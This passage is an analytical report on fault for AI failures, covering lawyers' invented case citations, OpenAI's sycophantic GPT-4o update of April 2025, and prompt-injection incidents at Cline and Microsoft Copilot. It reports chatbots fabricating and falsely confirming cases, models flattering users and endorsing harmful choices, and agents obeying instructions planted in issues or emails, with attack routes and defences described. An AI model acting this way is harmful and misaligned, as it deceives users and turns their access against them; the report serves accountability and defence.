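### Harsher words, uneven penalties

| Decision | False material | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
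| *Mata*, June 2023 | At least six invented decisions | $5,000, shared by two lawyers and their firm |
| *Ex parte Lee*, Texas, July 2023 | Nonexistent cases | None |
| *Ayinde*, England, 2025 | Five invented decisions | £2,000 each from the barrister and the law centre; referral to regulators |
| *Fletcher*, February 2026 | 16 invented quotations, five other serious misstatements | $2,500 |
| *Whiting*, March 2026 | More than two dozen fake or misrepresented citations | $15,000 from each of two lawyers, plus their opponents' appeal fees and double costs |

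Judges have become much less willing to accept ignorance as an excuse. In *Ex parte Lee*, a month after *Mata*, a Texas appeals court declined even to report the lawyer to the state bar. Elrod (2026), in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, wrote that if ignorance of the risks had ever been an excuse, "it is certainly no longer so". In England, Sharp warned that a public rebuke would rarely be enough, and that deliberately misleading a court with fake cases could lead to prison.

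The fines have not risen as steadily. The *Fletcher* fine was half the *Mata* fine, and a judge quoted in AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) rejected ignorance as an excuse but fined the lawyer only $1,000 and ordered a three-hour course. Candour still matters very much. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a Delaware case in which three lawyers broke conduct rules but the court fined only two. The third had received the brief at the last minute and took responsibility anyway. The lawyer in *Fletcher*, by contrast, blamed public versions of the cases on well-known legal websites. The court checked the summaries on those sites, found none of the false quotations, and called the answer misleading.

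### What checking costs

Looking up a case takes little time. If it takes five minutes and a lawyer's time is worth $300 an hour, checking the nine decisions that the judge demanded in *Mata* would have taken 45 minutes and cost $225. Even a lawyer who cared only about avoiding a $5,000 fine should have checked them if the chance of the fine was above 4.5%.

Reasonable care also means considering harm to other people. If fake citations waste ten hours of the opposing lawyers' time, at the same rate, and lose the client a claim worth $100,000, the harm is $103,000. The check is then worth making even if the risk it averts is only one in 460. Fake citations do not always lose the client's case. Charlotin told AFP that some lawyers still win because they were right on the merits, and Mata's claim failed because it was too late. But a New York judge ended one case as a sanction and ordered the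 lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the people who uncovered the false citations (Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*).

Checking citations now takes more work because the errors are often false quotations from real cases, as Elrod notes. Confirming that the case exists will not catch those. If it takes ten minutes to open a case and find the passage, checking the 21 items in *Fletcher* would have cost $1,050. A lawyer who cared only about money would skip the check unless the chance of a $2,500 fine was above 42%. Small fines are therefore a weak deterrent, but the precaution is still affordable because reading the cases is part of what the client pays for.

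Lack of access to case law is rarely a good excuse either. Schwartz knew of free websites where he could have entered a citation and read the decision. The barrister in *Ayinde* could have searched the National Archives' free database, and the court considered a lack of textbooks or subscriptions marginal mitigation at best.

It is nearly as clear that checking citations would have prevented the mistake as it is that checking was easy. An honest lawyer who looks for a case and cannot find it will leave it out. But the precaution has to include leaving out any case that can't be found, because Schwartz looked for *Varghese*, at least before the second filing, and still stood by it.

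### Why the court file is usually enough

An outsider can usually reach a verdict on the lawyer from public documents. The filing contains the citation, a search fails to find the case, and the lawyer normally has to explain the mistake in writing or under oath. In *Mata*, the court file even includes the ChatGPT conversation. All three parts that the verdict requires can therefore count as shown.

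Courts can fault a lawyer for invented citations without proof that the lawyer used AI. In *Ayinde*, the barrister denied using AI, and the court could not establish where the fake cases came from. In *Whiting*, the court made no express finding about AI and said that lawyers must read and verify every citation, however they obtained it (LawNext's *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (2026)).

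The file is less reliable for dividing blame among colleagues. When a judge first considered *Ayinde*, a paralegal appeared to have written an email dismissing the false citations as "cosmetic errors". The law centre later waived its right to keep its communications private, and its internal emails showed that the barrister had drafted the text and a solicitor had approved it. Sharp found the paralegal blameless, so an outsider relying on the earlier documents would have accused the wrong person. Official summaries can also be wrong, as when the *Ayinde* judgment gives the *Mata* penalty as $5,000 for each lawyer and for the firm, although it was $5,000 in all.

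### Whether the developer skipped a practice

ChatGPT also falsely reassured Schwartz when he finally asked whether *Varghese* was real, answering that the case "does indeed exist" and was available in two leading legal databases. OpenAI knew that its product could state falsehoods, since it warned users about them, so the documentation test is met. But in March 2023 no developer knew how to stop a language model from inventing facts, so OpenAI had no adequate fix of that kind.

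Connecting the chatbot to a search engine, so that it could link to real documents, was a partial safeguard. Microsoft had begun doing this with Bing in February 2023, which is some evidence that the safeguard was available, much as one tug line's use of radios was. But Microsoft's product was only weeks old, and later results suggest that search reduces the problem without removing it. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues, who found that legal research tools with access to real documents still hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%. Those rates include answers that cite a real case for a claim it does not support, so wholly invented cases were presumably rarer.

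By September 2025 the claim that no fix existed had become weaker. Elrod cites an OpenAI article from that month, *Why language models hallucinate*, in support of the view that the problem has "no end in sight". Yet the article argues that developers can reduce such errors by rewarding models for admitting uncertainty instead of guessing. It compares two of the company's models on short factual questions:

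| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The newer model gave slightly fewer right answers and about 65% fewer wrong ones. If invented cases fell by the same proportion, this change would probably have prevented any given invented case. That is a large assumption, because the models differ in other ways and the questions did not ask for case law. Still, as methods like this improve, it becomes harder for a developer to argue that it could not have done better. For lawyers, time mainly strengthened the evidence on documentation, while for developers it mainly affects affordability.

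The strongest candidate for a precaution that a developer skipped is to have the chatbot check every apparent case citation against a public database before displaying it, and flag any it cannot find. This is specific enough that two engineers would build the same thing, and Charlotin has developed an automated reference checker, so some form of it was clearly feasible by 2026. But the check would miss false statements about real cases, and it might flag genuine decisions that the database lacks.

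Court files seldom contain the evidence needed to judge the developer. Many do not identify the chatbot, let alone its version or whether it had access to search, and Charlotin's list sometimes gives the tool only as "implied" or "unidentified". A judge deciding whether to punish a lawyer doesn't need to know how often the chatbot invents cases or what its maker had tried. Without that information, the verdict on the developer is unproven in most of these cases, even where the lawyer's fault is fully established.

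## The flattering ChatGPT update of April 2025: a company's own account

In April 2025 an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, made the chatbot flatter users so heavily that OpenAI withdrew the update within days. In May, without an order from any court or agency, the company published an account of which tests it had run and whether its staff had doubts. Court files on invented citations usually lack this information.

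Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* defines it as a model "single-mindedly" pursuing human approval. Such a model tells users what they want to hear, for example by praising a bad business plan or dropping a correct answer when the user objects. The software developer Simon Willison told Fortune (2025) that people might make important decisions based on advice meant only to make them feel good.

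### Release and rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Users complained at once. The New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes one user who asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea. ChatGPT answered that it had potential. Another user wrote that they had stopped taking their medication and left their family, who they said were responsible for radio signals coming through the walls. ChatGPT reportedly congratulated this user for "taking control of your own life" (Taipei Times, 2025).

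Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT‑4o, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, put the number of weekly users at 500 million and attributed the flattery to too much attention to "short-term feedback".

The second explanation, on 2 May, described the training. OpenAI refines its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, several reward signals rate them, and training makes the highly rated kinds more likely. The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which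 had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI did not publish its real weights, but an invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 with users, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal carries 70% of the weight, the honest answer scores higher overall, 0.71 to 0.69. If that weight drops to 60%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68, and training starts to push the model toward flattery.

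### What researchers had already measured

The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra warned in 2021 that models trained on human approval might learn to please people instead of serving them well. In 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic, one of OpenAI's competitors, built tests for this behavior, called sycophancy. In each test, an imaginary user reveals a view about politics, philosophy or language research and then asks a multiple-choice question about it. Sycophantic models tend to choose the answer that matches the user's view.

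Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, report that Perez's team found larger models more sycophantic, and that training on human feedback did not reduce the problem and sometimes increased it. Wei's team also found that larger Google models were more sycophantic. Nearly all the models it tested on absurd sums rejected the claim that 1 + 1 = 956446 when the user gave no opinion, but they tended to accept it when the user agreed with it.

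In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants, including OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, on more realistic tasks.

| What the user did | What happened |
|---|---|
| Claimed to like, or to have written, a poem, argument or solution | Feedback became more positive |
| Questioned a correct answer with "Are you sure?" | Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions |
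| Hesitantly suggested a wrong answer | Accuracy fell by up to 27% |
| Credited a famous poem to the wrong poet | Assistants often repeated the error, though they could name the right poet |

The same study looked for a cause in 15,000 pairs of answers that people had compared for training purposes. Agreement with the user's views was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred, although no single feature changed the probability by more than about six percentage points. Anthropic's preference model, a program trained to imitate such choices, rated a persuasive sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction included an explanation, the model usually rated the correction higher, but on the hardest misconceptions it rated the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time.

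A developer who read this in 2023 had good reason to expect that rewarding a model for users' approval would encourage flattery. The amount of flattery was harder to predict, because optimising answers against Anthropic's preference model increased some kinds of sycophancy and reduced others.

OpenAI's own statements show that it knew about the risk, independently of the research literature. Its Model Spec, a public statement of how its models should behave, included a rule against sycophancy. Longterm Wiki's copy of OpenAI's first explanation links to that rule in the version of 11 April 2025, two weeks before the update. OpenAI also admitted that staff had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while". These statements therefore meet the documentation test.

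It is less clear that the earlier research and the April 2025 update show the same failure mode. The early studies mostly measured whether a model gave way on facts and opinions, while the worst replies in April 2025 endorsed people's feelings and plans. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) later found two kinds of sycophancy with different origins even within question answering. Under the shared-mitigation rule, the older research is a close precedent for being careful with users' ratings, because that precaution should reduce both flattery and false agreement. It is a weaker precedent for a release test, because a test of factual questions could miss a model that congratulates people for stopping their medication.

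### Would a test have stopped the release?

OpenAI acknowledged that its release process had no test for sycophancy. Some experts told the Times they were astounded, because Anthropic had been using one since 2022. Sharma and colleagues had also put their code and questions online, so OpenAI could have run those without designing its own test.

But little public evidence shows how this version, or a closely related one, would have scored. In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (2025), Steven Adler, who had led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities before he left, wrote that OpenAI should certainly have had sycophancy tests, but wondered what they would have shown. He then ran some on ChatGPT and called the results "extremely weird" on his blog, *Clear-Eyed AI*. A company would struggle to base a launch decision on results that puzzle an experienced tester.

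Earlier results also suggest that the update might have passed the standard tests. In 2023 Wei and colleagues noted that ChatGPT had shown no significant sycophancy in preliminary experiments, and Sharma's team found that a suggested answer swayed GPT-4 less than the other four assistants it tested. The test in which users ask for feedback on their own poems looks more promising, because people complained about overpraise in April.

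Suppose OpenAI had run a test of 300 questions and found flattery in 20% of the old version's answers and 26% of the new one's. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in twelve. With 3,000 questions, chance would be very unlikely to produce it. OpenAI could easily have added enough questions to measure the change well, but someone would still have had to decide whether a six-point increase was reason to stop a launch.

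OpenAI had made no such decision about behaviour in general. Its tests for hallucination and deception mostly tracked progress and did not block releases. *Evaluation blind spots and eliciting moving targets* (2025), a post on a statistics blog, says that problems with a model's personality could not stop a launch in the way that a failed safety test could. OpenAI might therefore have overruled a bad sycophancy score, as it overruled the other evidence it considered, or it might have given the score more weight because it was a number. So it is unknown whether a test would have prevented the incident without a rule that a bad score blocks the release.

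*Introducing the Glazing Score* (Thacker, 2025) describes a sycophancy test that Thacker and a friend built within days of the update ("glazing" is slang for excessive praise). Their work is good evidence that such a test takes little effort to build. Because they wrote it after the update, it is weak evidence that OpenAI would have caught the fault.

### The testers who thought it felt off

Before each launch, experienced OpenAI staff spend time talking to the new model, a step the company calls a "vibe check". Some of them reported that this version felt "slightly off". According to OpenAI, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during that testing, and some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. The automated evaluations looked good, as did the A/B test, in which a small share of users tried the new version. OpenAI released it and later described that decision as "the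 wrong call".

The Times gave a less favorable account in November 2025, after interviewing more than 40 current and former employees. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said the team had found the new version too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss this sycophancy. Four said users in the A/B test had been more likely to come back to the new version every day.

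OpenAI's account and the employees' account can both be literally true, because testers may have written "tone" in their reports and "sycophancy" on Slack. OpenAI admitted that testers had misgivings, so that claim counts as shown. The claim that they named the problem before the launch counts as supported, since three employees describe the channel and OpenAI's admission fits their story. OpenAI's statement that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy counts only as alleged.

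Even on OpenAI's version, the response was inadequate. The company described the vibe check as a way to catch what automated evaluations and A/B tests might miss, but overruled it because those same measures looked good. The A/B test was an especially poor reason because it measured whether people liked the answers, which the training had just rewarded. If a better update wins such a test 80% of the time and a flattering one wins 90% of the time, a win slightly raises the chance that the update is flattering.

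The executives deserve some allowance for hindsight. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in the previous year, and it did not say how many had also seemed slightly off to some tester. If most had, the remark would have been weak evidence of a problem. But the executives could have asked the testers for examples of what felt wrong without cancelling the update, and according to the Times, the testers had plenty to say.

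An earlier signal came in March 2025, when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other leaders received a stream of odd emails from people who felt ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had. Altman forwarded them to a few colleagues and asked them to look into it. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the Times that this got the behaviour "on our radar". A few such emails are weak evidence about a product with hundreds of millions of users, but they gave the company a reason to take the testers more seriously a month later.

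### What waiting would have cost

Unlike most quick repairs, OpenAI's rollback is good evidence of what the company could have done beforehand, because it only restored a version that had been running until the day of the release. OpenAI could have kept that version in place while it looked into the testers' doubts.

Delaying the update by a week would have lost users roughly a tenth of its benefit, since OpenAI had released five major updates in under a year and each one lasted about ten weeks. Few people were waiting for the changes, because OpenAI had expected them to be subtle and had not announced them in advance. Competition makes any delay less attractive to the company, but a week seems a small delay to accept to find out why its own specialists were uneasy.

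Removing sycophancy altogether would have been much harder. Wei and colleagues reduced it by further training models on examples in which the truth of a claim does not depend on the user's opinion. This took 20 minutes on 64 chips for the smallest model and six hours on 512 chips for the largest, which would cost only about $64 and $9,200 at an assumed $3 per chip-hour. But the models matched users' opinions only 4.7% to 10.0% less often, and the smallest one began to agree with every false sum.

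Many users also liked the warmth. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the cooler GPT-5 in August 2025, people complained that the new model had forgotten their rapport, and Altman soon restored the old one for paying customers (*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026)). The loss of that warmth is an objection to the view that OpenAI should have eliminated sycophancy, but a much weaker objection to the view that it should have briefly delayed the update.

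| Precaution | Documentation | Affordability | Causation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding the update until someone had resolved the testers' doubts | Shown | Supported | Supported |
| A sycophancy test before release | Shown | Supported | Unknown |
| Leaving users' ratings out of the reward | Shown | Supported | Supported, less firmly |

The evidence that users' ratings contributed to the model's flattery is less firm, because OpenAI changed several things at once. OpenAI wrote that the ratings "likely" amplified the problem. The Times reported that teams inside the company blamed giving too much weight to conversations that users liked. Leaving the ratings out of training looks practical, because OpenAI described the reward based on them as new, so earlier versions had apparently worked without it. Doing so would still have discarded useful information, since a thumbs-down usually means something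 went wrong.

### What OpenAI changed, and sycophancy in 2026

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behaviour problems block a launch, even when the only evidence was a tester's judgement. It also planned an early trial phase for volunteers and said it would publish the known limitations of even small updates. In August 2026 it did publish a system card when it gave ChatGPT a new default model (OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026)).

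GPT-5 was less validating than GPT-4o and pushed back more against delusional thinking, according to the Times. Psychiatrists at Stanford and the non-profit Common Sense Media found it better at detecting mental health problems, though it could miss harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. Commercial pressure continued, and in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version was not connecting with users and linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by year-end.

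Other developers still have this problem. An automatic classifier used by Anthropic found sycophancy in 9% of conversations where people had asked its model Claude for personal guidance. The rate was 25% in those about relationships and 38% in those about spirituality (quoted in Willison, 2026). Yao and colleagues examined 13 versions of openly available models at different stages of training. Models that had only learned to predict text seldom abandoned an answer because a user objected, but every model with further training did so. If the user named an alternative, most of these further-trained models abandoned high-confidence answers as often as low-confidence ones.

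These results cannot be combined into a ranking, because the tests measure different things. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) uses three tests. Perez's test counts how often a model mirrors the user's opinion. SycEval challenges the model's answers with four increasingly forceful objections, the last of which includes a citation. ELEPHANT uses posts from an internet forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and counts a reply as sycophantic if it excuses someone the forum blamed. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) identified five ways of measuring sycophancy and criticized researchers for not checking whether people perceive the answers as sycophantic.

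A company can therefore truthfully report a good score while its model flatters people in ways the test does not cover. This is also a reason to be cautious about faulting OpenAI for lacking "a sycophancy test" in 2025, because that criticism depends heavily on which test is meant.

### What a voluntary post-mortem is worth

| Date | Newly public evidence | Verdict on OpenAI the evidence could support |
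|---|---|---|
| 25–28 April 2025 | Users' screenshots; earlier research | Foreseeable, but nothing on what OpenAI did |
| Late April 2025 | First explanation: too much short-term feedback | Unproven: tests and warnings unknown |
| 2 May 2025 | Second explanation: no sycophancy test, testers overruled | Skipped practice supported |
| 8 May 2025 | Adler's "extremely weird" test results | The same, with more doubt about a test |
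| November 2025 | The Times: the Slack channel and the return rates | The same, with more blame |

OpenAI's second explanation, published on 2 May, did the most to change the verdict on whether the failure was foreseeable and preventable. Without it, outsiders would have known that ChatGPT had become overly flattering, but not that the company had overruled its own testers. They might have had to wait six months for the Times to report that, or longer for a lawsuit to reveal it.

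OpenAI stood to gain from candour. Willison (2025) had called its first explanation "relatively thin", but he was delighted with the second and compared it to a good post-mortem of a service outage. Developers who build on a company's models want to know that it understands its own failures. A company that publishes first can also choose which facts to emphasise. The admissions are still credible, because OpenAI had little reason to invent a mistake that a plaintiff could quote in court.

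The Times confirmed that testers had doubts, that there was no sycophancy test, and that OpenAI put the performance figures ahead of the testers' doubts. But OpenAI's account left out much that would help an outsider assign blame. It did not include the A/B test results or the testers' comments, mention the March emails, or say who made the decision. It listed "usage patterns" among the things an A/B test measures but did not say that people had returned more often with this version. Hannah Wong, OpenAI's spokesperson, told the Times that the company watches return rates because they show that ChatGPT is useful. Return rates may reflect usefulness, but flattery can also raise them.

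The most important omission from OpenAI's two explanations is that the version it restored also appears to have been too sycophantic. Altman had posted that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and according to the Times these included the restored version, which dated from late March. Both explanations described that version as more balanced, and it probably was more balanced than the withdrawn update. OpenAI did not want to restore an earlier version because it would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. Someone who read only the two explanations would have concluded that the problem lasted four or five days.

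The difference matters for judging harm. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, and some families have sued. An update that ran for less than a week can't explain harm that began before it or continued through the summer. Anyone judging those cases would have to ask what the company knew about its other versions, which OpenAI's two explanations barely cover.

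Companies also choose which failures to write about. In this case, users had already posted the evidence, and OpenAI could report that it had fixed the fault. A company has much less reason to publish an account of a problem that nobody outside has noticed or that it has not yet solved.

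## Prompt injection: a documented failure without a complete fix

Prompt injection is an attack in which someone places instructions in text that an AI system will read, such as an email or a web page, and the system obeys them as if they came from its user. Restoring an older version of the model, which could undo OpenAI's flattering update, does not help here. Researchers have known about the problem since 2022, and nobody has a complete fix. When an attack succeeds against a company's product, the failure therefore easily meets the documentation test, but the company may still have had no adequate way to prevent it.

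### Why there is no complete fix

The clearest official explanation is *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The NCSC advises the public and industry on computer security. In one of the post's examples, a recruiter asks a language model to score job applications. A candidate hides an instruction in their CV to approve the application, and the model may follow it. This is called indirect prompt injection because the candidate never had direct access to the recruiter's system.

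The older attack in the title, SQL injection, looks similar. An attacker types a database command into a web form, and a carelessly written site runs it. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which mark part of a request as data so that the database never treats it as a command. A language model receives the developer's instructions and the stranger's text as one sequence, with no such division, and predicts what comes next. David C therefore thinks prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way SQL injection is.

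A company that loses its customers' data to SQL injection today almost certainly failed to apply a complete and well-known fix. Because prompt injection has no complete fix, a company may lose the same data to it without having neglected any known practice, even though the harm to customers is the same.

### Four years of warnings

Simon Willison named prompt injection in September 2022. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, gave the first academic account of the indirect form and demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat. By 2025 OWASP, a non-profit that ranks software security risks, had ranked prompt injection first on its list for applications built on language models.

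In December 2025, OpenAI conceded in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* that prompt injection, like scams, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". OpenAI has an interest in describing its product's weakness as unavoidable, but the NCSC, which has no such product to defend, had reached much the same conclusion two weeks earlier.

Nothing published since has overturned it. At a conference in June 2026, OWASP researcher Ariel Fogel called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*). In July, four research teams broke AI agents within ten days, which *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) attributes to a single shared flaw. In August, OWASP again ranked prompt injection as the top LLM risk, although *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Coker, 2026)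 notes that there have been few incidents.

Some of these warnings also name a remedy, which makes them more useful to an accuser. David C advised developers to limit what a system can do after it has read untrusted text, and to enforce those limits with ordinary software rules instead of the model's judgement. *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the NCSC repeated the advice in August 2026, urging companies to isolate their agents, supervise them and tightly control their access.

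### The bot that answered strangers

Cline is a popular AI coding tool whose developers work in public on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Anyone with a GitHub account can open an "issue" to report a bug. On 21 December 2025, thirteen days after David C's post, Cline's team added a bot, built on Anthropic's model Claude, to read new issues and reply to them. They let it respond to anybody and run commands on its host machine.

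A stranger could therefore write an issue that made the bot run their commands. The bot did not have permission to publish software, but it shared temporary storage with an automated process that did. An attacker could tamper with that storage to steal the tokens (a kind of password) that Cline used to publish releases.

In *Clinejection* (2026), the security researcher Adnan Khan describes reporting the flaw privately to Cline on 1 January and trying three more times to reach the company, once by messaging its chief executive. Khan received only a ticket number, and published the flaw on 9 February. Cline's *Postmortem* (2026) confirms that the company had not dealt with the report until then, and that it removed the bot within 30 minutes of publication.

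Cline also replaced its publishing tokens, but it deleted the wrong one for npm, a registry from which programmers download software. On 17 February, somebody used the token that Cline had left active to publish an altered version of its command-line tool. The altered version installed OpenClaw, an AI agent that users had not asked for. Likhith (2026), writing for the security firm StepSecurity, counted about 4,000 downloads in the eight hours before Cline withdrew the release.

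The harm was small. Some of those downloads were probably automated, so fewer than 4,000 people may have been affected. OpenClaw is a legitimate program, and AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* records that Cline found no evidence that anyone's data was exposed. The harm could have been far worse, because Cline had recently celebrated five million installations and a malicious update would have run with the permissions of each programmer who received it.

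### What Cline knew and could have checked

The public warnings alone meet the documentation test in Cline's case, and from 1 January Cline also had a report about its own bot. It is less clear that this report meets the internal-signal test, because the public record does not show whether anyone at Cline read it before February. Not having read it would hardly be an excuse, since a company that publishes an address for security reports should read what arrives there. Cline called its own response time "unacceptable".

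A later warning plainly meets the test. On 10 February an anonymous person told Khan that they held working Cline tokens, and Khan passed this on to Cline. Cline replied the next day that it had replaced all the tokens. Its staff had looked at an npm page that showed no active tokens, but the page did not list the exposed one. Trying the old token would have been a better check, and Cline later admitted that it should have investigated more carefully.

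The evidence that this flaw could have been detected is unusually good. Khan tested the attack on a copy of Cline's project that differed only in a logging setting, and the bot followed the planted instructions in every attempt. Cline could have run the same test before switching the bot on.

It is a little less certain that the bot led to the theft. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* dates a series of test issues from a suspicious account to 31 January, and Khan found odd failures in Cline's nightly releases between that day and 3 February. Khan considers the bot the most obvious way in but could not confirm that the attacker used it. If the attacker did, Cline could have prevented the theft by removing the bot at any time in the 30 days after the first report.

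### Three kinds of mitigation

A complete fix would be a model that never obeys instructions in outside text, and no developer has one to sell. The accusation that Cline "failed to prevent prompt injection" therefore fails the affordability test.

Partial defences exist. Developers can train a model to give priority to its user's instructions, mark outside text so the model can recognise it, or run a filter that looks for attacks. OpenAI trained an automated attacker to find weaknesses in Atlas, its web browser with a built-in agent, and then trained the agent to resist the attacks it found. In one demonstration, a planted email caused the agent to send the user's resignation to their chief executive when the user had only wanted an out-of-office reply. OpenAI has since strengthened the agent, but its post about this work doesn't include figures for how often attacks still succeed.

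Without such figures, it is hard to fault anyone for omitting a partial defence. An attacker can usually try again, so a patient one would probably have got through even with the defence. If a defence stops 90% of attempts and each attempt has an independent chance of success, the attacker is more likely than not to succeed by the seventh. Real attempts are not independent, however. An attacker who learns from each failure will need fewer, while one who keeps repeating the same trick may never succeed.

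A defence's drawbacks matter as much as its success rate. Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* argues that a small filtering model will miss attacks that the main model can decode, while a filter as powerful as the main model makes every request slower and more expensive. Other defences may prevent the system from completing some legitimate tasks, and an accuser would need to know how many, based on tests using work like the company's own.

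The remaining option is to accept that the model will sometimes be fooled and to restrict what it can read or do. David C credits Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich with one of the first major publications on this approach, in 2025. For Cline, Khan recommended letting the bot read files and post replies but not run general commands or change files. Khan also advised the company not to use shared storage when preparing releases, a change that would have added a few minutes to each one.

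### Whether "do not give it that access" counts

Withholding access looks like an ideal mitigation under the tests because two engineers would implement it the same way, anyone can verify it, and it works even when the model follows an injected instruction. David C writes that if a system cannot tolerate the risk that remains, it "may not be a good use case for LLMs". The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* goes further and calls the use of agents for banking or confidential documents hard to justify while the flaw remains. On this view, a company can always leave out a feature it cannot make safe.

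The objection is that this reasoning would put every company at fault for every failure, since it could have switched its system off. David C relays a simple rule from a social media discussion: when a model reads text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. The Record notes that the person who proposed the rule acknowledged it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

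Both answers can be right, because the drawback of restricting a system depends on whether it can still do its job. A stranger on GitHub is allowed to read Cline's public code and post comments, but not to run commands on Cline's machines. Under the privilege rule, the bot would have had roughly the same permissions and could still have answered most issues. Cline could even have given up the bot, since it had managed without one until 21 December.

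In January 2025, the firm Aim Security discovered a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using an employee's emails and files. Through the flaw, later named EchoLeak, one email from an outsider could cause Copilot to leak confidential data without the employee clicking on anything. Aim reported it privately, and Microsoft fixed it by May. Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw, so this was a near miss at most.

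Microsoft had expected attacks of this kind. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports that Copilot already had a filter for planted instructions, removed outside links from its answers and blocked images from unapproved sites, but Aim found a way past all of them. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a close precedent, a Copilot flaw reported to Microsoft in February 2024 and fixed that July, in which a planted email gathered sensitive data but the victim still had to click a link. Keeping outsiders' emails away from internal data would have stopped both attacks, so under the shared-mitigation rule they are the same failure mode.

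Reddy and Gujral write that EchoLeak "fails by design" if Copilot never uses emails from unknown outsiders to answer questions about internal projects. They ran no experiments, but the logic is sound, since Copilot cannot follow instructions in an email it never reads. However, the rule would also stop employees from asking Copilot to answer a new customer's email using the company's price list, which is the sort of task people buy it for. A milder rule would let Copilot use outside email only when the employee asks for it. This would keep Copilot more useful, but in Reddy and Gujral's theoretical comparison of defences it does not stop the leak.

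Under the Hand formula, the burden of a precaution includes the usefulness that users lose, and Microsoft has not published how many of Copilot's useful answers depend on mixing outside email with internal files. It also matters whether the people who bear the risk get the benefit. A business that buys Copilot gets the benefit and most of the risk, and can reasonably accept both if Microsoft explains them. The programmers who downloaded Cline's altered release gained almost nothing from a bot that saved Cline's maintainers some work.

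OpenAI leaves part of this choice to users. It advises them to keep the Atlas agent logged out of websites when a task doesn't require an account, to give it narrow instructions, and to check purchases and emails before approving them. The Decoder objects to OpenAI's comparison of prompt injection with scams and social engineering, arguing that the comparison shifts responsibility onto users when OpenAI needs to find a technical fix. The same objection would apply to this advice if OpenAI used it in place of its own safeguards, but users know better than OpenAI which accounts a task requires.

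### The charge the evidence supports

| Party and precaution | Documentation | Affordability | Causation | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cline: a model immune to planted instructions | Shown | Contradicted | Supported | No adequate fix |
| Cline: no general commands for the bot | Shown | Shown | Supported | Skipped practice supported |
| Cline: trying the old npm token after the 10 February warning | Shown | Supported | Supported | Skipped practice supported |
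| Microsoft: no outside email in answers about internal matters | Shown | Unknown | Supported | Unproven |

The charge against Cline is that it failed to limit the damage from prompt injection, a known and unsolved problem. This is much easier to defend than the broader charge that it should have prevented prompt injection altogether. Cline did restrict the bot's permissions on GitHub and require a maintainer's approval for its main releases. It may well not have foreseen that an attacker could reach the tokens through shared storage. But it could have stopped the attack at the first step without foreseeing that route, by preventing the bot from running a stranger's commands.

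Cline's mistake with the npm token had little to do with AI. Any company can delete the wrong token, and checking that a stolen one no longer works is an ordinary precaution. Blaming the whole incident on prompt injection overlooks that check, which was the last and simplest chance to prevent it.

The same charge is harder to sustain against Microsoft, which had several limits in place before Aim found a way around them. The claim that Microsoft should have limited the damage is too vague unless the accuser names the access it should have withheld and shows that Copilot would still have been worth having without it.

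## OpenAI's agents and the Hugging Face breach of July 2026

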